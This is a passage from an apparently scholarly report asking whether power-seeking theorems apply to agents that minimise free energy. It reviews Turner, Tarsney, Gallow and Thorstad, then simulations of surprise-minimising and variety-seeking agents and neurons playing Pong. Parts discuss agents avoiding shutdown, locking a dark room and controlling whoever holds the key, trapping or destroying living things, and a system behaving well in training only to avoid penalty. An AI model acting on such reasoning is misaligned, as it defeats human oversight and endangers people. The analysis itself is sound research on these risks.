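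He also concedes that real options will rarely, if ever, rank by inclusion or interiority, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He proves that no ranking of *all* positions can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent must choose between the ability to eliminate one, leaving the other nine equally likely, and the ability to make one three times as likely as each of the rest.

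| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.111 | 0.250 |

The first agent wants protection against bad outcomes, and the second wants a better chance at the best outcome. Which kind of influence counts as more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, depends on which kind of agent is more common.

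This difficulty shrinks as the power an agent could gain grows. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better for an expected utility maximiser. Expected utility changes gradually with the lotteries available, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of such power, unless seeking it has very serious downsides or their prospects are already excellent. He thinks convergence might predict rather little in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life.

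Under this definition, even absolute power need not be power over other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings he suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves it to future work to establish when seeking power means taking it from others.

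### Being useful and being pursued

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts with randomly chosen desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He asks which choices such desires would make an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, more likely than chance to take, and finds three biases. Sia will tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

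The third bias resembles the result on keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. He also thinks the debate relies too much on definitions. If power means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, since more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful. In Turner and colleagues' model, deliberation takes no time or effort and there are no other agents, so extra options can never hurt the agent.

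His main objection is that power being useful to Sia doesn't show that she will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, he says, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. If all Sia wants is to fetch someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her.

Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad illustrates the differences with money. It would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes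 to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

The theorems provide a partial answer. They concern which action is optimal after all its costs are counted, and a model can represent those costs by giving low rewards to the states the action leads through. The theorems are therefore about what the agents in the model pursue. Thorstad accepts this for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but objects that neither is the disempowerment of humanity. An agent might keep its options open in order to save the whales, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from keeping options open to seizing everyone's resources.

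### Dreamland

Thorstad also suggests, as a deliberate trap, replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland over either room, at every discount rate.

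If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution and the agent maximises its average reward, adding ten dream states in which it can settle raises the share of reward functions that in effect favour switching off from 23.5% to 76.5%.

A defender of the theorems can accept this, in which case engineers have an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown. Or the defender can say that no sensible agent would be fooled, because it would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but points out that it abandons the style of argument that produced the original result. If ten dream states count for no more than one shutdown state, we can predict little about what agents will do from the number of states.

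The second answer is surely right, and a defender can add that staying alive leads to futures that differ in ways many agents might care about, while very few goals depend on the difference between the fiftieth sheep and the fifty-first. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the counting was supposed to work without such a claim.

The counts also depend on how finely the modeller describes the world. Suppose every state included a log of the actions the agent had attempted, and the same number of actions were available in every state. A shut-down agent would then have as many possible futures as a running one, because its attempts would still be logged even though they had no effect. If rewards were also independent and identically distributed, every state would have the same POWER.

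### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

An agent acts on the values it has, so Thorstad calls permutations of those values "motivationally inert". He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives values that favour robbing her, and these count as much as his actual values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

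So the counts are evidence about an agent's behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but he observes that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

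Krakovna and Kramar narrow the gap by counting only goals that fit the agent's training, but they still assume that the agent draws one of these at random. Their own example, CoinRun, is evidence against that assumption. Very many reward functions fit an agent that has always run to a coin at the end of a level, including ones that assign arbitrary rewards to every place it has never been. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the end. It had generalised wrongly, but in a simple and fairly predictable way, which is not what we would expect from a random draw.

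*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument that does not assume goals are drawn at random. An AI system with far-reaching goals that conflict with human preferences would behave well in training, because it would expect its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, training makes goals that favour power-seeking more common than counting possible goals would suggest. Testing the argument requires studying trained systems.

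Turner's opinions about AI risk have changed since he proved the theorems. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that collects both theorems, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he finds no good evidence that future language models will become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. The theorems are compatible with both opinions, because they count possible goals and do not establish which one an agent will have.

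## Do the theorems apply to systems that minimise free energy?

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues compare actions by counting the goals that favour each one. Link 4 of the argument requires this counting to apply to systems that minimise free energy. But the free energy principle assumes that a system lasts and describes how it moves, whereas the theorems assume a goal and describe the best plan for reaching it, even if that plan is to shut down at once.

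| Assumption | Free energy principle | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Every persisting system that meets the conditions of the derivation | Optimal agents in a finite world that they can observe completely |
| Source of goals | The states the system usually occupies | Any reward function, together with all its permutations |
| Measure of power | None | POWER, an average over many goals |
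| Quantifier | All systems | Most permutations of each goal |
| Horizon | None for present surprisal; the modeller chooses one for planning | A discount rate, or an unlimited future |
| Survival | Built into the preferences | A means to whatever carries the reward |

Few things both persist and plan. A boulder persists without planning, while an optimal agent rewarded for being switched off would plan to bring that about, and so wouldn't persist.

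Even if staying alive offered a million copies of what shutdown offers, Turner and Tadepalli's count would still allow an exception. So even if the theorems fitted free-energy-minimising systems exactly, they would support a claim about most of those systems, not all.

The treatment of time can even reverse a result. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem requires rewards that are never negative, but an agent that minimises surprisal in effect receives a reward of ln p for an outcome with probability p, which is never positive. Suppose the agent gives its usual living state a probability of 0.7 and shutdown 0.1. Each step of life then adds 0.357 to its total surprisal, and one visit to shutdown adds 2.303. Six steps of life add less than shutdown (2.140), but seven add more (2.497), so the agent would do better to shut down than to live for seven steps. A modeller can avoid this by counting the surprisal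 of shutdown at every later step too, but the theorem counts shutdown only once.

In the theorems, survival is a means to reward, because a dead agent can't collect most rewards. Survival is also a means in another approach Kiefer describes, the maximum occupancy principle. An agent following this principle tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, and avoids death because death would end that variety. An active inference agent whose preferences describe a living body avoids death simply because being dead is not one of its preferred states.

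### Four end states

The theorems and the free energy principle differ mainly in where goals come from. The theorems rest on reassigning rewards among states and counting the results. Kiefer explains that, under the free energy principle, the preference distribution can represent the states a system must stay within to persist. The following example and the calculations based on it are original to this report.

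An agent can shut down or go through a door that leads to three living states. It stays in whichever of these four end states it enters. Its preference distribution gives one end state a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. It considers only deterministic plans, so the risk of a plan is the surprisal of the end state it leads to, which is 0.357 for the favoured state and 2.303 for any other.

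The 0.7 can go on any of four states. If it is on one of the three living states, the agent stays alive, and if it is on shutdown, the agent shuts down. Three of the four placements therefore favour staying alive. This agrees with the theorems, and for the same reason, which is that there are more living states than shutdown states.

Now suppose that the agent is a persisting system whose preferences are a record of how it has lived. The 0.7 must then be on a living state. (Even 0.1 is too high for shutdown, since a living system has never been dead.) The agent therefore avoids shutdown, regardless of how many living states there are.

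If the example instead has one living state and three ways of dying, three of the four placements favour death, so counting them would lead us to expect most agents to die. But a creature whose preferences record its life still has the 0.7 on the living state, so it still lives. This version is more realistic for animals, since there are far more ways for a body to be dead than alive.

Such a creature also has no reason to keep its options open. In the earlier example with three living states, where the first has probability 0.7, suppose a corridor leads only to the first state and a hall leads to all three. The creature can reach its favoured state by either route, with a surprisal of 0.357, so it is indifferent between them. If the hall is even slightly unfamiliar, it takes the corridor.

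Across all four placements, the hall never does worse than the corridor, and it does better when the 0.7 is on the second or third living state. The theorems' conclusion that agents tend to keep their options open rests on facts like this. But the creature doesn't have those other preferences, and its own don't make the extra doors useful.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. But if the free energy principle is right, someone who has watched a system persist already knows roughly what it "prefers", and can rule out a preference for falling apart.

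Thorstad objects that permuted goals matter only if the agent could easily have had them. This objection applies especially to the creature in the example. Natural selection produces animals with varied preferences but removes the ones that prefer to die, so the survivors would avoid death whether living offered them three options or one.

### Preferences that a designer can reset

Many active inference agents differ from this creature. Kiefer notes that many simulations use a preference distribution that the modeller specifies separately from the agent's model of the world, and that in practice it works much like an ordinary reward function. An engineer can usually replace that distribution with another. This is close to what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability, so their theorem might apply to such an agent even if it doesn't apply to persisting systems in general.

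The 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't cover free energy minimisation in general, because it assumes that a plan's value is linear in the probabilities of the states it leads to, and free energy need not be. Under that assumption, a plan that leads to either of two states with equal probability is worth the average of the two, so it can never be worth more than the better one.

Risk, by contrast, can be lower for a random mixture of plans than for any plan in it, as the example of the two rooms showed. This is because risk is the average surprisal minus the entropy of the outcomes, and mixing plans can raise that entropy. For example, a certain outcome has an entropy of 0, while three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1.099.

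The entropy term can change what an agent does. Suppose the preferences are 0.4 for shutdown and 0.2 for each of three living states. Shutdown has a risk of 0.916 and any single living state has a risk of 1.609, so an agent limited to deterministic plans shuts down. If it can also choose a living state at random, its risk falls to 0.511 and it stays alive, even though shutdown is its most preferred outcome.

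Turner and Tadepalli's main result about decision rules doesn't cover this case either. It applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including rules that pick any option above a threshold and even rules that aim for as little utility as possible. But no assignment of utilities to the four end states could make a random plan better than every option it mixes.

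A lemma in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix requires less. It covers any way of scoring a set of options against a goal, as long as the score doesn't fall when outcomes are relabelled in the same way in both the options and the goal, or when options are added to the set. Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss active inference, but risk meets both conditions if a set's score is the negative of the lowest risk among its plans. Swapping shutdown with a living state in both the plans and the preferences leaves every plan's risk unchanged, and adding a plan can't raise the lowest risk.

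The lemma also requires that every permutation of the preferences be allowed, and that staying alive offer copies of the options that shutdown offers. The example has three such copies, so at least three times as many placements of the preferences favour staying alive as favour shutdown. This holds for random plans too. With preferences of 0.7 and 0.1, three placements favour staying alive and one favours shutdown. With 0.4 and 0.2, all four favour staying alive.

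So the theorem extends to an agent that minimises risk and has preferences that someone can reset freely. It is harder to extend to an agent that minimises expected free energy, because expected free energy also includes ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on how noisy the observations are in each state, which stays the same when a designer changes the preferences.

Suppose the preferences are over the end states, shutdown always gives the same blank reading, and each living state gives one of eight equally likely readings. The ambiguity of a living state is then 2.079.

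| Position of the 0.7 | Shutdown | Best living state, clear readings | Best living state, noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| On shutdown | 0.357 | 2.303 | 4.382 |
| On a living state | 2.303 | 0.357 | 2.436 |

With clear readings, the agent stays alive whenever the 0.7 is on a living state. With noisy readings in the living states, it shuts down in all four placements, because those states are too hard to read. If shutdown had the noisy readings instead, the agent would stay alive in all four. The number of living states doesn't determine the outcome in either noisy case. The agent's preferences can be reset, but doing so doesn't change what it does in these cases, so it isn't retargetable in the theorem's sense.

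Many active inference agents also don't always take the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In Kiefer's description, they choose among plans at random, and a plan's probability falls exponentially as its expected free energy rises. With clear readings and four deterministic plans, such an agent picks each end state with exactly the probability that its preference distribution assigns to that state, if nothing else distinguishes the plans. It stays alive 90% of the time in three placements and 30% of the time in the fourth. Turner and Tadepalli's results do cover this rule, which they call Boltzmann rationality, because without random outcomes or noise each plan's expected free energy is a utility with the sign reversed.

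An agent must also be competent enough for a new goal to change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a learning algorithm that explores too poorly to get out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The trained player stays in that room whatever value someone gives to the treasures outside, so it isn't retargetable towards leaving. A better explorer might find a sword in the next three rooms. If it stayed in the first room because it valued a key there more than the sword, swapping the two values would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

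An active inference agent with a short planning horizon has the same limitation as DQN. If the woman in the cabin considers only tonight, she will not go out to cut wood, however strongly someone makes her prefer a warm night next week. Retargetability therefore depends on planning and skill as well as preferences, and a system can persist for a very long time with little planning or skill.

### POWER against empowerment

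Writers who connect active inference with power usually do it through empowerment. Link 4 concerns POWER, the quantity in the theorems, so the argument has a gap if the two measures differ. Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix to their paper that they do differ.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" objects that calculating empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look, which ignores how much the agent discounts the future. In one of the paper's small worlds, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it never settles on a value as the agent looks further ahead.

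A shuttle bus shows how this can happen. Each minute, the bus must move between a central station and one of three terminals. If the driver starts at the station, she can be at any of the three terminals after an odd number of minutes, so her empowerment is 1.099. After an even number of minutes she must be back at the station, so her empowerment is zero. Her POWER, however, converges to 0.625 as the discount rate approaches 1, if each stop has an independent reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Her best strategy is then to alternate between the station and the terminal with the highest reward.

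Turner and colleagues also give a pair of worlds in which empowerment is the same at every horizon, although one of them gives the agent more control over its whole path. By analogy, two restaurants might each offer two starters and two desserts. In the first, the starter determines the dessert, while in the second, the diner chooses each course separately. Empowerment is the same in both because it counts the options for each course on its own, and she has two starters one course ahead and two desserts two courses ahead. But only the second restaurant always lets her have both the starter and the dessert she prefers.

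POWER reflects the difference. Suppose each dish has an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the dessert's reward repeats at every later step. At a discount rate of 0.5, her POWER is 0.617 in the first restaurant and 0.667 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring the information actions carry about whole paths could fix empowerment, but they think POWER suits their models better because it is based on how well an agent can do.

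This advantage creates a problem for link 4. POWER is an average over goals, and it isn't obvious which goals to include for a system with fixed preferences. If the average covers only the creature's own preferences, the corridor and the hall give it the same POWER, and a cell containing everything it wanted would give it as much as an empire. If the average covers many goals, the hall gives it more, but only because of goals the creature doesn't have, and minimising its own surprisal gives it no reason to raise that average.

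Empowerment can be defined without specifying an agent's goals, but active inference agents don't automatically pursue it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) separates an active inference agent's motivation from the rest of its machinery and relates it to other motivations, including empowerment and the search for knowledge. Kapelko adds empowerment to the quantity that the agent minimises, then checks whether the resulting model can describe a list of instrumental goals. It describes self-preservation as a combination of curiosity and empowerment, and recursive self-improvement as one or the other. Kapelko finds no instrumental goal that the model can't describe, but notes that nobody has a precise list. The model's ability to describe these goals doesn't show that a system without the added empowerment term would pursue them.

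### Dreamland and the dark room

Link 4 implies that an agent that wants as many options as possible and one that wants its sensations to vary as little as possible are seeking the same thing. That would be odd, because they would choose differently between the two closed, harmless places where each literature's thought experiment imagines an agent might settle. The first agent would choose Dreamland, Thorstad's network of sheep-counting states, because it has many places to go, and the second would choose the dark room, because nothing happens there.

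The usual replies are that the dream states are all nearly the same and that an animal expects a varied life. Both are reasonable, and both rely on what a particular agent values rather than on the number of states or the fact that the agent minimises surprise.

The example with four end states shows one way the two cases differ. If ten dream states replace shutdown, and the creature divides its probability of 0.1 for shutdown equally among them, settling in one dream state has a surprisal of 4.605, twice the figure for shutdown. Wandering among all ten with equal probability has a risk of 2.303, the same as for shutdown. Adding dream states therefore doesn't make Dreamland more attractive, because the creature's preferences are probabilities and must add up to 1. Rewards have no fixed total, so each extra state adds another chance of a high reward.

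Dreamland is favoured again if a designer redraws the preferences, with the 0.7 equally likely to go on any of the thirteen states, because ten of the thirteen placements favour it. As before, the result comes from reshuffling the preferences, not from minimising surprise.

Thorstad defines Dreamland so that an agent there can't leave or affect anything outside. A dark room, however, has a door, and an agent that wants to stay inside may expect somebody to open it. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to lock the door and perhaps to control whoever holds the key. How far it would go depends on how likely the interruption is and how much the agent would dislike it, which the theorems don't determine.

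## Simulated agents that minimise surprise

An agent that minimises surprise in a dark room might lock the door to keep its surroundings predictable, or it might just sit still. Several research groups have built agents with this objective or a related one, and given them no other task. Some took control of their surroundings because their world kept changing, and some because they had preferences that only control could satisfy. Others withdrew to a place where little happened.

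One simulated agent that minimises surprise without gaining control is enough to refute link 3 as a claim about all systems. Simulations can't prove the claim, however many agents gain control, because the experimenters chose the worlds, the available actions and what the agents could see. They are more useful for finding the conditions under which control appears, since an experimenter can change one feature and keep the rest fixed. Simulations have no bearing on link 1 because, unlike a boulder, these agents minimise surprise because somebody trained or programmed them to do so.

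### Keeping order in an unstable world

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward at each step was the logarithm of the current state's probability under a distribution fitted to the states the agent had already met in that episode. The researchers did not specify any preferred states, so the agent in effect preferred familiar ones.

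In their version of the video game Tetris, pieces made of three squares fall onto a board four squares wide and ten high. The agent records how often each square has been full. If a square has been empty nine tenths of the time, the agent's reward is −0.105 when it finds the square empty and −2.303 when it finds it full. New pieces arrive whatever the agent does, and it can clear them only by completing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent rewarded for not losing.

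Two novelty-seeking agents did badly in the same world. They built more and more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell as training went on. A simulated humanoid robot that minimised surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while the novelty seekers learned to jump off.

Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they become disordered when nobody intervenes. To check this, they estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited:

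| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Random agent | Surprise-minimising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Assault | 193.1 | 181.8 | 124.9 |
| Berzerk | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

In Tetris, random play creates almost as much disorder as seeking it, and the surprise minimiser removes most of that disorder. Berzerk stays fairly orderly unless the player disrupts it, so minimising surprise there barely differs from acting at random. In River Raid, the surprise minimiser was worse than the random agent at minimising surprise. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, because most lack Tetris's built-in disorder.

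In the game Assault, the agent mixed control with withdrawal. It hid on the left of the screen, but it was also good at shooting enemy ships.

Minimising surprise can also require exploration that the objective itself doesn't encourage very well. In a game called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies beyond doors that move between episodes. The best plan is to accept more surprise early on while looking for the doors. The agent found this plan only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places.

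### Losing on purpose

Some of these agents stayed alive because the researchers prevented them from dying. In two games based on the shooter Doom, agents learned to end each episode as soon as they could, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues therefore switched on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could keep its boards similar by quickly stacking every piece in one tower and losing. The researchers changed the rules so that losing cleared the board without ending the episode or resetting the agent's record of it, which meant the agent had to learn to complete rows.

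The Tetris reward is never above zero, so an agent that loses early also avoids further penalties. For the same reason, staying alive for seven steps scored worse than visiting the shutdown state once.

One could defend the changes by pointing out that animals don't get to start again, which seems fair, but the changes alter what the Doom result means. The agent learned to dodge fireballs to keep its view steady, since an explosion is an unusual sight. It wasn't acting to persist, because a fireball can't kill an agent in god mode.

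### Hiding, watching and stopping things

The Tetris agent can see the whole board, but an agent with a narrower view can avoid surprise more easily by looking somewhere else. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tested this in a grid of 15 by 15 squares where the agent sees only the 5 by 5 area around it. One of the two rooms is empty, and the other contains five moving particles. The agent can "tag" a nearby particle to stop it permanently.

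They trained agents on several objectives for five million steps and then tested each objective in 150 runs. Three of the objectives led to quite different behaviour:

| Objective | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Make what it sees unsurprising | Often hides in the empty room and leaves the particles moving |
| Gain information about the current state of the world | Finds the particles and watches them |
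| Keep its beliefs about the world certain and unchanging | Finds the particles and stops them |

The agents in the last row learned a model of the world that includes things out of sight. Such an agent can solve the problem by tagging the particles but not by hiding from them, because when it hides it still believes that they are moving about next door and doesn't know where they are. Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses sight of a goat, goes to find it and then builds a fence round it.

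Whether minimising surprise leads to control can depend on whether the surprise is about what the agent senses or about the hidden state of the world. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an earlier free energy proof, which uses the entropy of the senses to bound the entropy of the hidden world, assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between the two. That assumption fails for any agent that can leave a room and stop seeing its contents.

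They also tested an agent that was rewarded for an estimate of its empowerment, a measure of control. It looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did, but it didn't control them. It gained less control than the agent pursuing certainty, although it had to estimate its empowerment from images, and a better estimate might have changed the result.

The agent's behaviour also depended on the details of its objective. In a world with a bouncing box, the main version of the agent walked up to the box and froze it. A version with an extra reward for information tended instead to pin the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing in the gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that a box that still moves a little keeps supplying information.

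These results come closest to the kind of power people fear in machines. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots placed together would probably learn to trap or disable each other, and that an agent near living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it predicted that cooperation would reduce its future uncertainty more. They didn't test either case, but the reasoning follows directly from the objective.

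In the experiment, the agent's drive to control ends once it has tagged all five particles, because none are left to stop. If each particle could be on any of 100 squares with equal probability, the agent's uncertainty would be 4.605 nats per particle, or 23.026 for all five, and each tag would remove one fifth of the total. People are a much larger source of uncertainty than five particles, though, so an agent that could stop them might go on doing so for much longer before it had no reason to continue.

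The experimental setup also helped the agent a lot. A separate curious agent gathered experience for its world model, and without that experience it might never have learned that there was anything to stop. The researchers chose worlds containing things it could affect, and tagging took only a move. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, point out that neither empowerment nor active inference explicitly counts the energy that control requires. For an animal, pursuing every source of uncertainty would soon take more energy than it was worth.

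### Agents that seek variety

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave their agents something close to the opposite objective. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent receives more reward for doing improbable things:

Reward = −α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and p is the probability that state *s′* follows. The weights α and β set how much the agent values variety in its actions and in what happens next. With α at 1 and β at 0, an agent that picks evenly among nine actions gets an average reward of 2.197 per step. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so it gets zero. At a discount rate of 0.9, choosing evenly among nine actions forever has a value of 21.972 and death has a value of zero, so the agent eats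 in order to keep moving.

In a grid of four rooms with food in each, the variety-seeking agent visited every room. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and a random walker soon starved. In another world, a simulated mouse had to lure a cat away from the food by running round an obstacle. The variety-seeking mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

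In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz (2023) had already compared this objective with two others, in a grid and in a task where a cart balances a pole. The empowerment seeker held the pole upright, where a small push can send it either way. In the grid, it tended to stay in the middle of a room and went to the food when its energy ran low. The agent that minimised expected free energy also kept to a few states. Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz note in a poster on the comparison that even a tiny preference for a food source made this agent's behaviour completely predictable. The variety seeker, by contrast, swung its pole about.

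Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world with discounting and no time limit, their free energy agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. Such an agent increases its total reward by staying alive, but once its survival is secure, further control adds nothing.

They also tested control over another creature. An agent could press a lever to open or close a fence, which confined a randomly wandering pet when closed but never blocked the agent. With β at 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since using the lever was another way to vary its actions, and the pet spent most of its time shut in. With β at 1, the variety in the pet's movements also counted as valuable, and the agent left the fence open nearly all the time.

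A negative β would penalise unpredictable events, giving the agent a reason to keep the pet shut in. This suggests that the sign of β could determine whether the agent frees or confines the pet, though nobody seems to have run the experiment with a negative β. Kiefer points out that a negative β also makes the agent's objective approximate empowerment.

Kiefer objects to how these comparisons treat active inference. The agents could see everything, so ambiguity did not affect their plans, although the main purpose of active inference is to cope with hidden causes. β was 0 by default, so the agents described as seeking varied actions and states sought only varied actions. Kiefer also disputes the claim that active inference always settles on one plan, because some versions include a bonus for keeping several plans under consideration.

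### One food source is enough

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, repeated the comparison with some information hidden from the agents. The world was a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went, and an agent could tell whether a corner had any only by standing in it. The active inference agent's preferences gave equal probability to every combination of position and energy, except for a low probability of having no energy left.

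That agent stayed close to one food source. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strictly the agent follows the plan with the lowest expected free energy. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised it from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer, but the entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7. That is like going from an even spread over about 15 squares to one over 2.

At a setting of 0.8, the active inference agent and the variety seeker lived about equally long. The variety seeker travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent.

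Making the world partly hidden therefore gave the active inference agent another reason to stay at the food source, where observations are clearest, and didn't lead it to explore. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the agent to roam more in a world where uncertainty is spread over many places, which is plausible but untested.

Of all these experiments, this one gives the clearest counterexample to link 3. The agent plans, minimises expected free energy and keeps itself alive, yet it makes little use of a second food supply that it could easily reach. It has little need of the food in the other corner, because an empty source refills with a probability of 0.2 at each step and a full one supplies 15 units. Staying put doesn't save energy, since the agent uses one unit per step whether it moves or not. In a harsher world, one source might not be enough, and the same agent might then have reason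 to keep watch over both.

The empowerment seeker also stayed near one source, but that result is harder to interpret because the agent looked only five steps ahead. The corners are eight moves apart, so it could never take the other source into account. Looking ten steps ahead would have required too much computation.

### How the designer models death

The variety seeker in the 2026 study still had β at 0, and death still counted as having no variety. Kiefer thinks the second assumption gets the physics backwards. A dead body falls apart and its matter can end up almost anywhere, so death should increase entropy.

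A small change to the model makes it best for the agent to die as soon as possible. Suppose that α and β are both 1, that a living agent chooses evenly among nine actions whose results are certain, and that a dead agent's remains move at random among 100 equally likely states. The agent then scores 2.197 per step while alive and 4.605 per step once dead. Kiefer concludes that such agents avoid death only because their designers have already separated the agent, with its list of actions, from everything else.

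In all these designs, the researchers chose how the agent would treat death. Berseth and colleagues stopped episodes from ending early, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave death a value of zero, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave it a low probability in the agent's preferences. The latter two add that the score for reaching a dead state determines how cautious their active inference agent is. The simulations can therefore show how an agent behaves once it has a reason to survive, but not that the reason comes from minimising surprise.

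### Control that preferences call for

Preferences also determine what an agent controls. In another Tetris experiment, Berseth and colleagues kept the game and the objective the same but changed the agent's expectations. Before the game began, they filled the agent's record with a board they had drawn. One drawing showed a box and another a checkerboard. The agent placed its pieces to imitate the drawing, because that was now the least surprising way for the board to look.

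*Active Inference* reports an experiment from 2026 that measures control directly, by calculating an agent's empowerment as it moves through a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is trapped there and sees the same thing whatever it does next.

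| Where the agent is | What it can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A gamble between cheese and shock, or a look at the cue | 1 bit |
| At the cue | Cheese, a shock, or another look at the cue | 1.585 bits |
| In either arm | More of the same | 0 bits |

At the start, going left and going right count as one option because the agent expects even odds from both. Once it has seen the cue, they count as two options. The researchers let the agent look only one step ahead, so it couldn't visit the cue as part of a longer plan to reach the cheese. It went there for the information alone and gained 0.585 bits of control as a result.

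The size of that gain depends on how one describes the maze. The researchers note that a standard software version has 24 possible observations, which include the agent's position. Every action there already leads to a different observation, so empowerment starts at its maximum and the cue can't raise it. They built a smaller maze to make the effect visible, and set the agent's beliefs about it by hand instead of having the agent learn them.

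The agent's preferences matter at both steps. An agent that preferred to see the same thing twice would go straight into an arm and immediately lose all its empowerment. The agent that prefers cheese visits the cue, reaches the highest empowerment the maze allows, and then uses it to enter the arm with the cheese, where its empowerment falls to zero.

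## Living systems: neurons in a dish, and organisms that persist with little control

Living neurons have no programmed preference distribution, so researchers can use them for a test that they can't run on programmed agents. If cells with no assigned goal begin to control their surroundings whenever those surroundings become unpredictable, that would be good evidence for link 3.

### Neurons that play Pong

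Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, built DishBrain to look for this. They grew roughly a million brain cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip covered in electrodes. A computer ran a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a bouncing ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells. The choice of electrode represented the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, represented how near it was. Firing in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and firing in another set moved it down.

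When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, then a four-second pause, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues predicted from active inference that the cells would change their activity to avoid the random pulses, which required hitting the ball.

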